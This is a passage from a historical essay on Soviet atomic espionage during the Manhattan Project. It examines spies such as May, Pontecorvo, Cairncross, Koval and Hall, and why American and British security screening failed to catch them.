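The British may have had their own reasons for wanting May to gather information in Chicago. He later told an MI5 interrogator that his superiors in Canada had unofficially asked him to keep his eyes and ears open there. When he came back, they told him to write nothing down, because a written report could embarrass the British government. May lied to the same interrogator about other things, so his account needs support. Brown offers a little by citing a letter that Chadwick sent to a British scientist at Los Alamos in September 1945: "We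 cannot leave all our information behind and go home with empty hands." If May's story is true, an American who had noticed his curiosity might well have attributed it to British ambition.

### What May gave the Soviet Union

The GRU ran a group of sources in Canada through Colonel Zabotin, the Soviet military attaché in Ottawa. Around the end of 1944, Moscow told Zabotin to make use of May. One of Zabotin's officers, Lieutenant Angelov, visited May's Montreal flat unannounced, and they met several more times. May had already made his last trip to Chicago, so an American watching him there would probably not have seen him meet a Soviet officer.

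May gave Angelov two uranium samples. One was about a milligram of uranium oxide, slightly enriched in uranium-235, in a small glass tube. The other was a smaller amount of uranium-233, spread thinly on platinum foil. Uranium-233 does not occur in nature in useful amounts, but reactors can make it from thorium, a fairly common metal. It can sustain a chain reaction, so it offered another possible route to bomb material. One of Zabotin's assistants flew to Moscow with the samples.

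The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought that May had probably stolen the samples in Chicago. A Canadian royal commission in 1946 did not know where he had obtained them but suggested Montreal. The dates make Montreal slightly more likely. Angelov's instructions to ask for uranium-235 date from about the spring of 1945, months after May had last been in Chicago, though May could have taken something earlier. According to John Cockcroft, the head of the Montreal laboratory, May had certainly learned about uranium-233 from experiments in Chicago.

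May also gave Angelov a written report on atomic research. A telegram Zabotin sent to Moscow on 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bomb, shows some of what May knew or had guessed. May reported that the test in New Mexico had used plutonium and that the Hiroshima bomb had used uranium-235. He said the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge was producing 400 grams of uranium-235 a day, with plutonium production perhaps twice as large. The telegram contains nothing about how either bomb worked. The royal commission concluded that nobody in Canada could have revealed that.

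The first evidence against May came from the papers that Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy, took with him when he defected in September 1945. Chadwick wanted the Canadians to detain May. The security services preferred to let him go home to a post in London. They hoped to watch him meet his next contact outside the British Museum, but May did not turn up.

May signed a confession under questioning on 20 February 1946, and it was the only evidence a prosecutor could use in court. He admitted handing over the samples and the report but said that most of the information had since been published or soon would be, which the Attorney General disputed at the trial. May also said that he had acted for "the safety of mankind" and had taken the money against his will. The royal commission put the payment at no less than $700 and two bottles of whisky. He pleaded guilty on 1 May 1946,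 was sentenced to ten years in prison and was released in December 1952.

May had confessed to much less than he had done. Shortly before he died in 2003, he told his step-granddaughter that he had borrowed research documents, many of them American, from the Montreal laboratory's library. A Soviet agent took them to Ottawa, copied them and returned them. May also said he had first helped the Soviet Union in 1942, by passing on a warning that Germany might use radioactive poisons, although in 1949 he had told MI5 that he was recruited just before he left for Canada.

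May gave this account when he was dying, almost sixty years after the events, so it is not ideal evidence. But it agrees with Gouzenko, who said in 1945 that May had been a Soviet source for years, and May had no obvious reason to exaggerate at the end of his life. If he copied even the reports of the laboratory's theorists, he gave away a great deal, because a later technical review credits those roughly eighty secret reports with working out most of the important parts of modern reactor theory.

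### Bruno Pontecorvo

Bruno Pontecorvo worked on the same Canadian reactors as May. He was Italian and had studied in Rome under Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor. Pontecorvo moved from Rome to Paris, then escaped to the United States when the Germans arrived in 1940. He used neutrons to search for oil in Oklahoma before joining the British team in Montreal early in 1943.

Pontecorvo was also a communist. Coldspur's *Liverpool University*, a blog post that assumes he was a spy, is useful mainly for its dates. He joined the French Communist Party on 23 August 1939. In September 1942 FBI agents inspected his house in Oklahoma while he was away and found communist literature. The FBI later said that on 2, 16 and 19 March 1943 it had written about him to British Security Co-ordination, which represented the British secret services in America. That office cleared him on 3 March and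 did not follow up the letters.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy missed this in 1951. It wrote that Pontecorvo might have revealed himself during his two years in America but that the FBI had no responsibility for checking. If Coldspur's account is correct, the FBI had checked and had warned the British, on whose assurance the MED relied.

In January 1944 Pontecorvo and other scientists from Canada took part in secret discussions at the Chicago laboratory. He did not become a British subject until 1948. He helped to design the heavy-water reactor at Chalk River and knew something of the problems of building the Hanford reactors, but he had no direct contact with work on weapons. He stayed in Canada until January 1949, when he moved to Harwell, where Fuchs worked.

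In early March 1950, just after Fuchs went to prison for spying, Harwell's security officer questioned Pontecorvo about his family, and Pontecorvo admitted to having communist relatives. British officials decided to steer him into a professorship at Liverpool. He accepted the post, left for a holiday in Europe on 25 July with his wife and three sons, and flew with them from Stockholm to Helsinki on 2 September. The family did not come back. Pontecorvo reappeared in Moscow in 1955 and spent the rest of his career in Soviet physics.

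Pontecorvo's flight to the Soviet Union was almost certainly arranged with Soviet help, and from September 1950 it gave Soviet scientists access to everything he remembered. It is poor evidence that he was spying in 1943. He may have fled because Fuchs had been caught and he expected to be next, but a communist who had never spied could also have fled out of fear.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ranked Pontecorvo the second most damaging of the atomic spies, though it admitted that he might have betrayed nothing before he fled. It reasoned that Fuchs knew more about uranium-235 than about plutonium, that the Soviet Union needed detailed information on reactors, and that Pontecorvo could have supplied it. But May could have supplied it too, and he later said that he had handed over the laboratory's reports, so the Soviet Union may not have needed a second spy in Montreal to get this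 information.

Scientists who had known Pontecorvo did not agree on how useful he was to Moscow either. Fermi thought he was brilliant but uninterested in atomic technology, and expected him to help the Soviet Union through his general ability as a physicist. Franco Rasetti, another colleague from Rome, said that secrets from 1945 were no longer secrets. The British minister responsible for Harwell told the House of Commons that Pontecorvo's recent access had been very limited, but that nobody could rule out that he had learned something useful to an enemy.

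### What the French took home

Montreal also leaked to France. Several of its scientists were Frenchmen who had brought their country's early reactor research to Britain in 1940, and they did not regard the results as Anglo-American property. In July 1944 they sent Jules Guéron to tell General de Gaulle, who was visiting Canada, the bare facts about the bomb. They chose Guéron because he was the only one of them who had not signed the British Official Secrets Act.

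Lew Kowarski, another member of the French group, asked Cockcroft at the end of 1945 what he could take back to Paris. Cockcroft was then dealing with the discovery that May was a spy. He told Kowarski to take no written documents but added that a little notebook could hardly count, and pointed to one of his own thick black ones. Kowarski packed all his laboratory notebooks, which contained data on Canada's first experimental reactor and on plutonium production, into a diplomatic bag and delivered them to the French embassy in London.

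The Quebec Agreement barred such transfers without American consent. Cockcroft was a loyal official, and he seems to have thought he was being fair to a colleague. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a prominent communist, led the French atomic programme. Brown wonders in a footnote whether Kowarski's information went from Paris to Moscow, but has no evidence that it did.

### Engelbert Broda in Cambridge

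Before Montreal, Kowarski worked at the Cavendish, where he supervised Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist. Broda had been a communist student leader in Berlin, and the Nazis had briefly imprisoned him. He reached London in April 1938. Within months Special Branch, the police department that watched political suspects, believed he led a group of Austrian communists there. The government interned him twice and released him twice, the first time after the Nobel laureate Sir William Bragg wrote on his behalf.

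When Broda joined Tube Alloys around the end of 1941, MI5 raised a question. The department that employed him replied that the research had two parts and that he would not work on the more secret one. This probably meant he would work on the reactor, which the British called the "boiler", and not on the bomb. But he worked on the chemistry of uranium and plutonium, which mattered to both, and the scientists at the Cavendish discussed everything freely.

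The arrangement weakened as the work changed. In May 1943 MI5 warned that there was "a definite risk" that anything Broda learned would reach the Communist Party. A month later Michael Perrin, the deputy director of Tube Alloys, told colleagues that the bomb and the boiler were now closely associated. Most of the people on the less secret work had left for Canada, so Broda was now seeing more of the secret side. Perrin was also reluctant to warn Kowarski because he had no doubt Kowarski would tell Broda within the hour.

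By June 1944 Broda's employers had decided that "at all costs" they would not send him overseas. British officials could therefore single out a cleared scientist they doubted and keep him away from the Americans, but they did not do so with Fuchs or May. They also left Broda in a laboratory that worked on the same problems as those in Montreal and Chicago.

MI5 never proved its case against Broda. An officer wrote in November 1945 that he had always suspected him of scientific espionage but had no definite proof. After reviewing the files in 1953, the service felt sure that Broda had spied during the war. It also thought that he might have recruited May. The two men had worked in the same laboratory in 1942, and in 1953 May married Broda's former wife, Hildegarde. May never named his recruiter, even when he finally confessed to his step-granddaughter. She was Broda's granddaughter, which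 would have given May a good reason to leave the name out if it was Broda's.

Better evidence came from Moscow, where Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, made notes from the service's old files in the 1990s. The notes describe a productive wartime source, code-named "Eric", in the British atomic programme. Historians have since identified him as Broda, who returned to Vienna in 1947, had a distinguished career as a chemist and died in 1983 without being charged.

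### A secretary's desk

People with access to finished reports could spy successfully without scientific training, although the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy believed that successful atomic espionage required a trained scientist or specialist. The committee was right about spies who had to explain a bomb from memory.

Melita Norwood was a secretary at the British Non-Ferrous Metals Research Association in London, an industrial body that did metallurgical work for Tube Alloys. She had been a Soviet agent since the 1930s. Her employers trusted her with their correspondence and files, and she copied papers that passed through the office. The papers concerned the behaviour of metals, including uranium, and would have been of some use to engineers building a reactor, but they did not show how to design a bomb.

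The public learned of Norwood's spying only in September 1999, when she was 87. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected to Britain in 1992, had brought out notes on her file. She admitted passing information, but the authorities did not prosecute her. Mitrokhin's notes and her admission are strong evidence that she was a spy, but the evidence of how much any single paper helped is weaker.

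### The British papers of 1941

The earliest important leak came from the centre of the British government. In 1940 John Cairncross, a civil servant recruited by the Soviets some years before, became private secretary to Lord Hankey, a minister. Hankey sat on a committee that supervised the British atomic work. The historian John Earl Haynes says in an oral history, cited by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, that Cairncross could therefore see all the atomic reports that reached Hankey's office. Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross* quotes his biographer, Richard Davenport-Hines, as saying that Cairncross was passing cabinet papers to his Soviet controller from June 1941.

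By July 1941, when the MAUD committee reported, Britain had something worth stealing. OSTI's *The MAUD Report* calls the committee's work the most influential study of whether a bomb was feasible. A reader in Moscow could learn from the committee's report that serious scientists expected a bomb before the war ended, and which material they meant to use.

Cairncross denied passing it on. He admitted to spying but maintained that he had only helped the Soviet Union against Hitler. Burrell, writing in *The Independent* after Cairncross's death, reported that KGB files contradicted him. Pavel Fitin, the wartime head of Soviet foreign intelligence, wrote in a memorandum that the first material on the British and American atomic work arrived from Cairncross at the end of 1941, and he described it as valuable and highly secret. Burrell also reports that the KGB actively helped to make the story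 public, so his account calls for some caution.

A footnote in other KGB documents names Donald Maclean, a British diplomat code-named "Leaf", as the source of the 1941 papers. The KGB prepared these documents for a Russian scientific journal, and they are cited in a letter to The New York Review of Books defending the memoirs of the Soviet intelligence officer Pavel Sudoplatov. According to the letter, Cairncross denied on the telephone that he had been responsible.

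The disagreement may come from the Russian word *list*, which means "leaf" but is also the Russian spelling of the composer Liszt's name, Cairncross's code name. Vassiliev's notes, published as Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated*, identify "Liszt" as Cairncross and show that his controllers were asking him about uranium-235 in 1941. In December, the London station reported that two American scientists had visited Britain in connection with uranium-235 and that "Liszt" had been unable to find out why.

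Decrypted cables are also consistent with Cairncross being the source. Venona was the American programme that deciphered Soviet intelligence messages of the 1940s, and the notes in Wilson Center's *Venona London KGB* trace "Leaf" to a London cable of 1 September 1941. The codebreakers compared "Leaf" with "Homer", the cover name for Maclean in the traffic, as if they were different people. Cairncross is therefore the likelier source, although the evidence does not establish which papers he handed over. He privately confessed to MI5 in 1964 that he had spied, and made a limited public confession in 1979, but the atomic allegation came out only in the 1990s.

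Moscow was slow to act on what it received. According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, suspected that the 1941 reports were a trick to draw the Soviet Union into expensive and useless research.

### Donald Maclean in Washington

Maclean was probably not the source in 1941, but he had much better opportunities later. He became a first secretary at the British embassy in Washington in 1944. Venona shows that the texts of British telegrams he had stolen were going from Washington to Moscow in March 1945. He also saw the file on the May case. In London the same papers went to Kim Philby, who ran the Secret Intelligence Service's work against Soviet spies and was a Soviet spy himself. Philby passed their contents to Moscow, so Soviet intelligence could follow the investigation of its source.

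In 1947 Maclean became the British secretary of the Combined Policy Committee in Washington. The committee's work included the supply of uranium ore. A government that knew how much ore the Americans had could estimate how many bombs they might make, although the committee's papers would not have helped it build an explosive lens. A physicist at Los Alamos had no need to see the ore figures. The Atomic Energy Commission also gave Maclean a pass that let him walk around its headquarters without an escort.

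The decrypted telegrams are strong evidence that Maclean was a spy, but nobody has established in detail which of the committee's papers he gave away. He left Washington in 1948 and fled to the Soviet Union in May 1951, as British investigators were closing in on him. A month earlier, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had named four people with inside access as the betrayers of the atomic project, but its list did not include Maclean, Broda, Norwood or Cairncross.

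## How did spies pass American screening?

In 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew of only one American who had definitely betrayed secrets from a job inside the bomb project, an Army machinist named David Greenglass. The other three people on its list had come through the British programme. Historians have since added more names, including the Americans Theodore Hall, George Koval, Russell McNutt and Oscar Seborer, none of whom Britain had vouched for.

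Screening failed in three ways. The MED made no check of its own on Fuchs. It made only shallow checks on several of the Americans, missing facts that a few interviews would probably have turned up. And General Groves knew about the risk with Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and accepted it. More thorough investigation would have corrected the shallow checks, but it would not have changed Oppenheimer's clearance, because Groves already had the file.

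A routine clearance relied mainly on what people had written about themselves and what the government already knew. The MED kept its fuller inquiries for doubtful cases, so an American whose papers looked ordinary was unlikely to be investigated further. Greenglass, Seborer and Koval were soldiers and did not have to apply for work on the bomb. The Army sent them to the project because it was short of people with technical skills.

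### Two recruits of Julius Rosenberg

Greenglass grew up on the Lower East Side of New York and joined the Young Communist League in 1938, at 16. The Army assigned him to Los Alamos in the summer of 1944. He made moulds for the explosive lenses used in the implosion design and eventually became foreman of a machine shop. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded from his testimony that he could find out far more than his job required.

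Greenglass gave Harry Gold, who was also Fuchs's courier, sketches and written descriptions of the lens work. He also handed over two lists, one of scientists connected with the laboratory and one of people there who might be willing to spy. At the Rosenberg trial he testified that he had passed on a diagram of the bomb with an explanation. He was not a physicist, but he knew about the mechanical side of the weapon, which a theorist like Fuchs might have described less well.

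An investigator who had talked to Greenglass's old classmates and neighbours would probably have heard about his politics. The same inquiries could have led to his sister Ethel and her husband, Julius Rosenberg, who helped persuade him to spy. Early in 1945 the Army dismissed Julius from a civilian job with its Signal Corps because he had been a communist. Nobody seems to have connected him with Greenglass, who went on making bomb parts for the Army. The FBI reached Greenglass only in June 1950, after Fuchs had described Gold and Gold had confessed.

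The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy believed that Greenglass was the Rosenbergs' only source on atomic energy, but Julius had also recruited Russell McNutt, a civil engineer at Kellex in New York, who supplied plans for the K-25 plant. Historians identified McNutt in 2009 from Vassiliev's notes on the KGB files.

It is unclear what checks anyone made on McNutt. His link with Rosenberg was the most important thing to find, but it would have meant little to an investigator in 1944, when Rosenberg still held his Army job. The Army's fences at Oak Ridge also gave no protection against McNutt, because the drawings were in an office in Manhattan.

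### The Seborer family

Oscar Seborer's relatives would have worried almost any investigator. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) reports that all the children in the family were drawn to the Communist Party. Oscar's brother Noah was a member, and his sister Rose held administrative posts in the party's New York organisation. The eldest brother, Max, never formally joined, but his first wife's sister had handled mail for the people plotting to kill Leon Trotsky.

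Oscar joined the Army in October 1942. Klehr and Haynes write that he had already begun studying electrical engineering at Ohio State University, while Los Alamos National Laboratory says the Army sent him to the university for training. His engineering background led to postings at Oak Ridge and then, in December 1944, at Los Alamos. Klehr and Haynes found no sign that he had trouble with security until after the war.

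In August 1949 the commander of the Navy sonar laboratory where Seborer worked recommended removing him as a security risk. A loyalty board overturned the recommendation and asked for further investigation, and in April 1950 the laboratory concluded that it could keep him. He transferred to a Navy office in Washington, where he was the only man in his unit without a clearance. He resigned in June 1951 and sailed for Europe a month later with his brother Stuart, Stuart's wife and her mother. They settled in East Germany and later in Moscow.

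These post-war inquiries were into Seborer's communist associations and produced no hint of espionage. Much of the family's communism predated the war, so a similar inquiry in 1944 would probably have found it, which might well have kept him out of Los Alamos. Seborer was a private, and the Army could have sent him to repair radios elsewhere with almost no harm to the project.

The FBI learned by accident that Oscar Seborer was a spy. Jack Childs, a senior American communist, was secretly working for the bureau. In November 1954 he heard a Canadian party official discussing the name Seborer with Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had worked for Amtorg, the Soviet trading agency in New York. Needleman wanted to know what had become of the brothers in Moscow. Over the next year Childs coaxed the reason out of him. "Oscar was in New Mexico—you know what I mean," Needleman said, in an office where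 the FBI had hidden a microphone. He later wrote on a piece of paper that Oscar had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the paper.

The FBI could not question people freely about the Seborers without making Needleman suspect Childs, one of its most valuable informants. The case stayed secret until Klehr and Haynes found it in a few dozen pages among tens of thousands that the FBI had released. They matched it with a 1947 message from KGB headquarters, recorded in Vassiliev's notes. The message describes a group organised by someone at Amtorg that included three brothers, one of whom, code-named "Godsend", had been at Los Alamos. Because two separate sets of records largely agree, one of them from inside Soviet intelligence, the identification is about as secure as it could be without a confession.

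Nobody knows what Seborer gave away. In the 1947 message, KGB headquarters wrote that the group had hardly been used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that Seborer gave information to the GRU earlier, but their evidence is circumstantial. They also infer that he must have contributed something important because the Soviet Union awarded him the Order of the Red Star in 1964. The report of the award comes from a blog post about his funeral, and the Soviets may have been rewarding him for information from his Navy jobs.

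*Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) traces Seborer's jobs at Los Alamos through the laboratory's records. He belonged to a group developing the electrical circuit that fired all the bomb's detonators at the same instant. Unless the detonators fired together, the explosive lenses could not squeeze the plutonium evenly. His superiors valued him, and two group leaders competed for his time in the weeks before the New Mexico test.

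In January 2020 the New York Times reported that Seborer's knowledge had probably exceeded that of the three spies already known at Los Alamos, but Carr rejects this. Seborer knew a few electronic components well but would have known nothing about producing plutonium and little about the physics of the weapon, and Carr considers his information about as valuable as Greenglass's. This argument depends partly on how well compartmentalisation worked. Greenglass had learned things outside his job, and laboratory rules let staff leave safes open as long as someone with authorised access was watching the contents. Still, a technician would have had to learn a great deal from other people's offices to rival Fuchs.

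### A Soviet officer in the US Army

George Koval, a trained GRU officer, served in the US Army under his own name. He grew up in Sioux City, Iowa, where his father was secretary of a communist organisation that encouraged Jews to settle in the Soviet Union. In 1932 the family moved to the Soviet Far East. Koval became a Soviet citizen, graduated in 1939 from the Mendeleev Institute, a chemical college in Moscow, and joined the GRU. In October 1940 he returned to America on a small tanker. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, he later said he simply walked through the control point at San Francisco with the captain and the captain's family.

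The GRU sent Koval to gather information on chemical weapons, not to steal the bomb. The Russian historian Vladimir Lota writes that his controllers tried to keep him out of the Army. A New York electrical company that served as cover for the GRU obtained a year's deferment for him. The Army drafted him when the deferment ran out in February 1943.

Koval lied on his induction papers, claiming that his parents were dead and inventing jobs to account for his years in the Soviet Union. He mentioned some recent chemistry courses at Columbia University but not his Moscow degree. The Army noticed his ability and sent him to study electrical engineering at the City College of New York. His fellow students were about ten years younger, and one of them, Arnold Kramish, noticed that he never seemed to do homework. In the summer of 1944 the Army selected Koval, Kramish and about a dozen others for the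 bomb project.

At Oak Ridge he became a health physics officer, responsible for monitoring radiation. The job came with a top-secret clearance and gave him a reason to go almost anywhere on the site. Compartmentalisation did little to restrict him, because many parts of the project needed radiation monitoring.

Koval reported to the GRU on the production of polonium, a rare radioactive element, and on its shipment to Los Alamos. Polonium was used in the initiator, a small device that supplied the burst of neutrons the plutonium bomb needed at exactly the moment when the explosive had squeezed its core. On 27 June 1945 the Army moved Koval to the secret laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that worked on polonium for the initiator. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he met regularly with a Soviet contact until early 1946 and passed on details of the work at Dayton.

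How much this helped the Soviet Union is disputed. In 2007, when President Putin posthumously made Koval a Hero of the Russian Federation, the Russian Defence Ministry's newspaper claimed that Soviet engineers had made the initiator for their first bomb to his "recipe". As a military newspaper honouring a military spy, it had good reason to exaggerate his contribution. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, makes the more modest point that Koval knew polonium from Oak Ridge played some part in the weapon, which would have helped the Soviets connect the work at the two sites.

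A serious investigation would have exposed Koval's lies. When FBI agents went to Sioux City in the 1950s, neighbours remembered that he had talked openly about his communism as a boy. The family's move was not a secret either. In 1936 the editor of a communist Yiddish newspaper in New York visited the Kovals and told his readers how well they were doing in their new home. A search for his parents' death certificates might have been enough to raise suspicion.

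Smithsonian Magazine gives several reasons why nobody caught Koval. Security officers were looking for German agents, Groves preferred Army investigators to the FBI, and the project may have valued talent above a clean record. The last reason fits Oppenheimer much better than Koval, because nobody had seen Koval's record. The Army took him at his word and gave him a job he was well qualified for.

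Robert S. Norris, Groves's biographer, calls Koval's posting "just a lucky hit for the GRU". This is more convincing than the idea that Moscow arranged it, because Koval's controllers had tried hard to keep him a civilian. But any Soviet agent with plausible paperwork and a scientific education could have had the same luck.

Koval left the Army in February 1946 and sailed for France in October 1948, before anyone in America suspected him. He was already in Moscow when the FBI began investigating him in the mid-1950s, and its file grew to more than a thousand pages. Lota described Koval's work in a 2002 book but called him by his code name, "Delmar". The public learned who Delmar was at the ceremony in 2007.

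### Theodore Hall

A deeper check might have done less to stop Theodore Hall. He was 18 when the project hired him from Harvard on the recommendation of the physicist John Van Vleck, so there was little past to investigate. An investigator might have found left-wing opinions and friends, including his former roommate, Saville Sax, but could not have found any spying because Hall had not yet begun.

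Hall had worked on the bomb for some months before he decided to approach the Soviets. In October 1944 he went home to New York on leave, supposedly to celebrate his nineteenth birthday, and visited Amtorg. An employee there gave him the name of Sergey Kurnakov, a writer on military affairs who also worked for Soviet intelligence. Hall gave Kurnakov a report on Los Alamos, its scientists and the basic science of the bomb. Sax took a copy to the Soviet consulate, pretending he had come to ask about relatives. Kurnakov described Hall as pale and slightly pimply, with dirty boots, and exceptionally quick at answering scientific questions.

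Hall's information was more valuable than his age suggested. He had helped to measure how much uranium a bomb would need, then moved to experiments on implosion, where he led a small team while still a teenager. He later gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, independently of Fuchs, and neither man knew that the other was spying.

In old age, Hall said he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly of the bomb. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, distrusts this explanation, partly because Hall gave it more than fifty years later, and suspects that Hall was strongly influenced by a clever young man's confidence in his own judgement. A questionnaire was unlikely to reveal either motive. The best chance of catching Hall came after he had his clearance, when he began travelling to meet people and receiving visitors.

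The Army withdrew his clearance in June 1946, long after he had given the design away, for reasons other than suspected espionage. His brother's British wife had written that she had heard he was working on something that went up with a big bang, and jokingly asked whether he could send one for Guy Fawkes Day. Army security also discovered that he had been receiving left-wing publications at Los Alamos for about a year, apparently without the censors noticing. He left the Army with an honourable discharge.

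American codebreakers identified Hall in January 1950 from a Soviet cable that gave his name and Sax's. The FBI questioned him in March 1951 but never charged him. Wellerstein points out that Hall had used different couriers from Fuchs and Greenglass, so their courier, Harry Gold, could not testify against him. The government published the cable in 1995. Hall came close to confessing in 1997, admitted his spying in a 1998 television interview, and died in 1999.

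### Suspects whom the Army removed

Army security and the FBI did find suspected spies at Berkeley and Chicago during the war. In February 1943 they learned that information about Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory was reaching the Soviets. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, a Communist Party leader on the West Coast had advised a party member at the laboratory to stay in his job and learn about the secret work. Employees passed information to the party, which gave it to the Soviet vice-consul in San Francisco. In April investigators learned that a Soviet embassy official had given a party leader money for espionage.

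The laboratory dismissed the suspects. The Army then drafted those it could and gave them harmless jobs where it could watch them. This protected the laboratory without anyone having to prove espionage in public.

The National Counterintelligence Center treats the Berkeley spying as established but does not name the suspects. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy named Steve Nelson, a Communist Party organiser in California, and Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at the laboratory. However, it put the charges in a section of its study for allegations untested in court. The government later prosecuted Weinberg for perjury, not espionage, and a jury acquitted him in 1953. The investigators had good grounds for removing people from secret work, but those grounds are weaker evidence that any particular person handed over secrets.

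Less than a year after the first investigations, security officers decided that another Berkeley scientist had told Soviet consular officials about reactors, some chemistry and the newly arrived British scientists. The MED had him dismissed at once. The same caution applies here, because a dismissal required much less evidence than a conviction.

The evidence is stronger in the Chicago case. Arthur Adams, a GRU officer and experienced engineer, had made contact with several employees of the Metallurgical Laboratory by early 1944. The FBI discovered his activities in April, and the laboratory dismissed the employees it suspected. Investigators saw Adams meet Clarence Hiskey, the chemist who had moved to Chicago from Columbia. When the FBI secretly searched Adams's New York apartment, it found espionage equipment and notes on experiments at Oak Ridge.

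One of the dismissed employees, almost certainly Hiskey, was a reserve officer. The Army called him to active duty and posted him to northern Canada. Security officials then discovered that he had taken highly classified papers with him, confiscated them from his baggage and transferred him to the Pacific.

Adams evaded the FBI and left the country. A reporter later exposed the affair and congressional committees held hearings, but the authorities never arrested or tried anyone for the spying (The MIT Press Reader, *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, 2023). The papers in the baggage are good evidence that Hiskey broke the rules. His meeting with a Soviet intelligence officer makes an innocent explanation hard to believe, but no one has proved what he gave Adams.

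Screening had not stopped these suspects from getting their jobs. At Chicago, the FBI was following a Soviet agent, who led it to the employees. At Berkeley, the employees' contacts with party leaders similarly drew attention to them. Perhaps no one would have looked closely at Greenglass, Hall and the others unless such contacts had exposed them too.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

Groves knew far more about Oppenheimer than the Army knew about Koval or Greenglass. When Groves chose him to direct Los Alamos in February 1943, Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance from the civilian office that had previously run the research. He had supported several communist-front organisations in the 1930s and kept giving money through party channels until the spring of 1942. His wife, brother and brother's wife were all former communists. The National Counterintelligence Center writes that he never joined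 the party, though historians still argue about this.

The Berkeley investigation reopened the question because several suspects were associates of Oppenheimer. On 29 June 1943 Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, the Army counterintelligence officer in charge, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Pash suggested replacing him as soon as possible or training a deputy who could take over.

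But Pash recommended keeping Oppenheimer and warning him. He thought Oppenheimer cared about his reputation and the honour that success would bring, and would therefore cooperate with a government that left him in charge. Pash also wanted to assign him two trained counterintelligence men as bodyguards, supposedly to protect him from enemy agents, who would also watch him.

Groves visited Los Alamos and on 15 July ordered Oppenheimer's clearance. A few days later he repeated the order in writing, telling the MED to issue the clearance "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer", whom he called "absolutely essential to the project". In 1947 he told the Secretary of War that no agency concerned only with military security would have cleared Oppenheimer. He had studied the record, concluded that Oppenheimer was fundamentally loyal and decided that the project needed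 him.

Accepting the risk in this way had advantages that Fuchs's clearance lacked. Groves, who made the decision, had seen the evidence, knew what the job involved and was responsible for the result. He had also made a judgement that somebody could revisit. Because the MED knew what it was worried about, it could watch Oppenheimer, and counterintelligence men accompanied him almost continuously. No reliable evidence has emerged that he gave secrets to the Soviet Union, but that does not prove the method was safe, since Groves could have been wrong about him.

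In late August Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend at the University of California had been acting as a go-between for Radiation Laboratory employees and the Soviets. He refused to name the friend, saying he was sure that the man was no longer involved. Groves eventually ordered him to answer, and Oppenheimer named Haakon Chevalier, who taught French literature. The university dismissed Chevalier, although the National Counterintelligence Center thinks it unlikely that he ever passed on secrets. Groves kept Oppenheimer in charge of Los Alamos even though he had withheld a name from security officers to protect a friend.

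## Why did the security force miss the spies who mattered most?

Counterintelligence men accompanied Oppenheimer almost everywhere, but they missed the four spies historians have identified at his laboratory: Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Seborer. As Wellerstein points out, Groves's security force listened to telephone calls and read mail, yet it caught no spy at Los Alamos. It was good at tracing careless talk and following known Soviet agents to the people they met. The Los Alamos spies kept quiet, and nobody was following the couriers who collected their papers.

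### What the investigators found

The project's official history records more than 1,000 general investigations of subversion, more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, adding that the power of God was infinitely greater. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless.

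This work made sense, because any careless remark might have been a sign of real espionage, but it mostly uncovered people who talked too much. The usual penalty was a reprimand, a reminder about the Espionage Act and a warning not to do it again.

The National Counterintelligence Center writes that investigations found about a hundred instances of espionage, but the official history calls them *suspected* cases, so there were probably far fewer actual spies.

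Officials believed they had stopped the spies. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a 1944 page of the official history, which claims that prompt action had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". The page also praises agents who had posed as painters, exterminators and gamblers, and one who had worked as a hotel clerk for over two years. By the end of 1944, Fuchs had given Gold information on gaseous diffusion, and Hall had handed over a report on Los Alamos. The officials' record looked good partly because they could count only the cases they had detected.

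This confidence lasted until the end of the war. On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman told Stalin that America had a new bomb of exceptional power. Stalin said he was glad and hoped the Americans would use it. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, concluded that Stalin had not grasped the bomb's importance.

### Hiding the whole project

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy argued that the force had spread itself too thinly. The project's existence was secret, so a clerk who knew almost nothing about bombs could still have alerted Germany to it. Security officers therefore had to worry about the whole workforce, not just the few hundred people who could have told the Soviet Union much.

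The range of the security force's duties supports this argument. The force checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for references to the project. It inspected contractors' offices, checked their recruitment and read their stock registration statements. It also investigated every fire, accident or breakdown without an obvious cause. When the first large magnets failed at the electromagnetic plant, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt in its cooling system. The force never established a case of enemy sabotage. Well over half of the cases in the official count were leaks or suspected sabotage.

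Groves also kept the secret from most of Congress, on the principle that nobody should have access merely because of his office. This became difficult when the project needed at least $600 million for one year. In February 1944 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, and the Senate's leaders were told in June. A year later Congressman Albert Engel, who had heard rumours of waste, demanded to inspect the plants, and Stimson had to talk him out of objecting to the funds in public. Dealing with Congress is a poor explanation for missing Fuchs, because it took up the time of very senior people who would not have investigated him themselves.

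Early in 1944 the project's leaders reported that they had discovered no espionage by Germany or its allies, "although there have been suspicious indications". They had been right to prepare for it, since they could not have predicted that none would come. But by then they also knew that the Soviets were spying.

### Spies from an allied country

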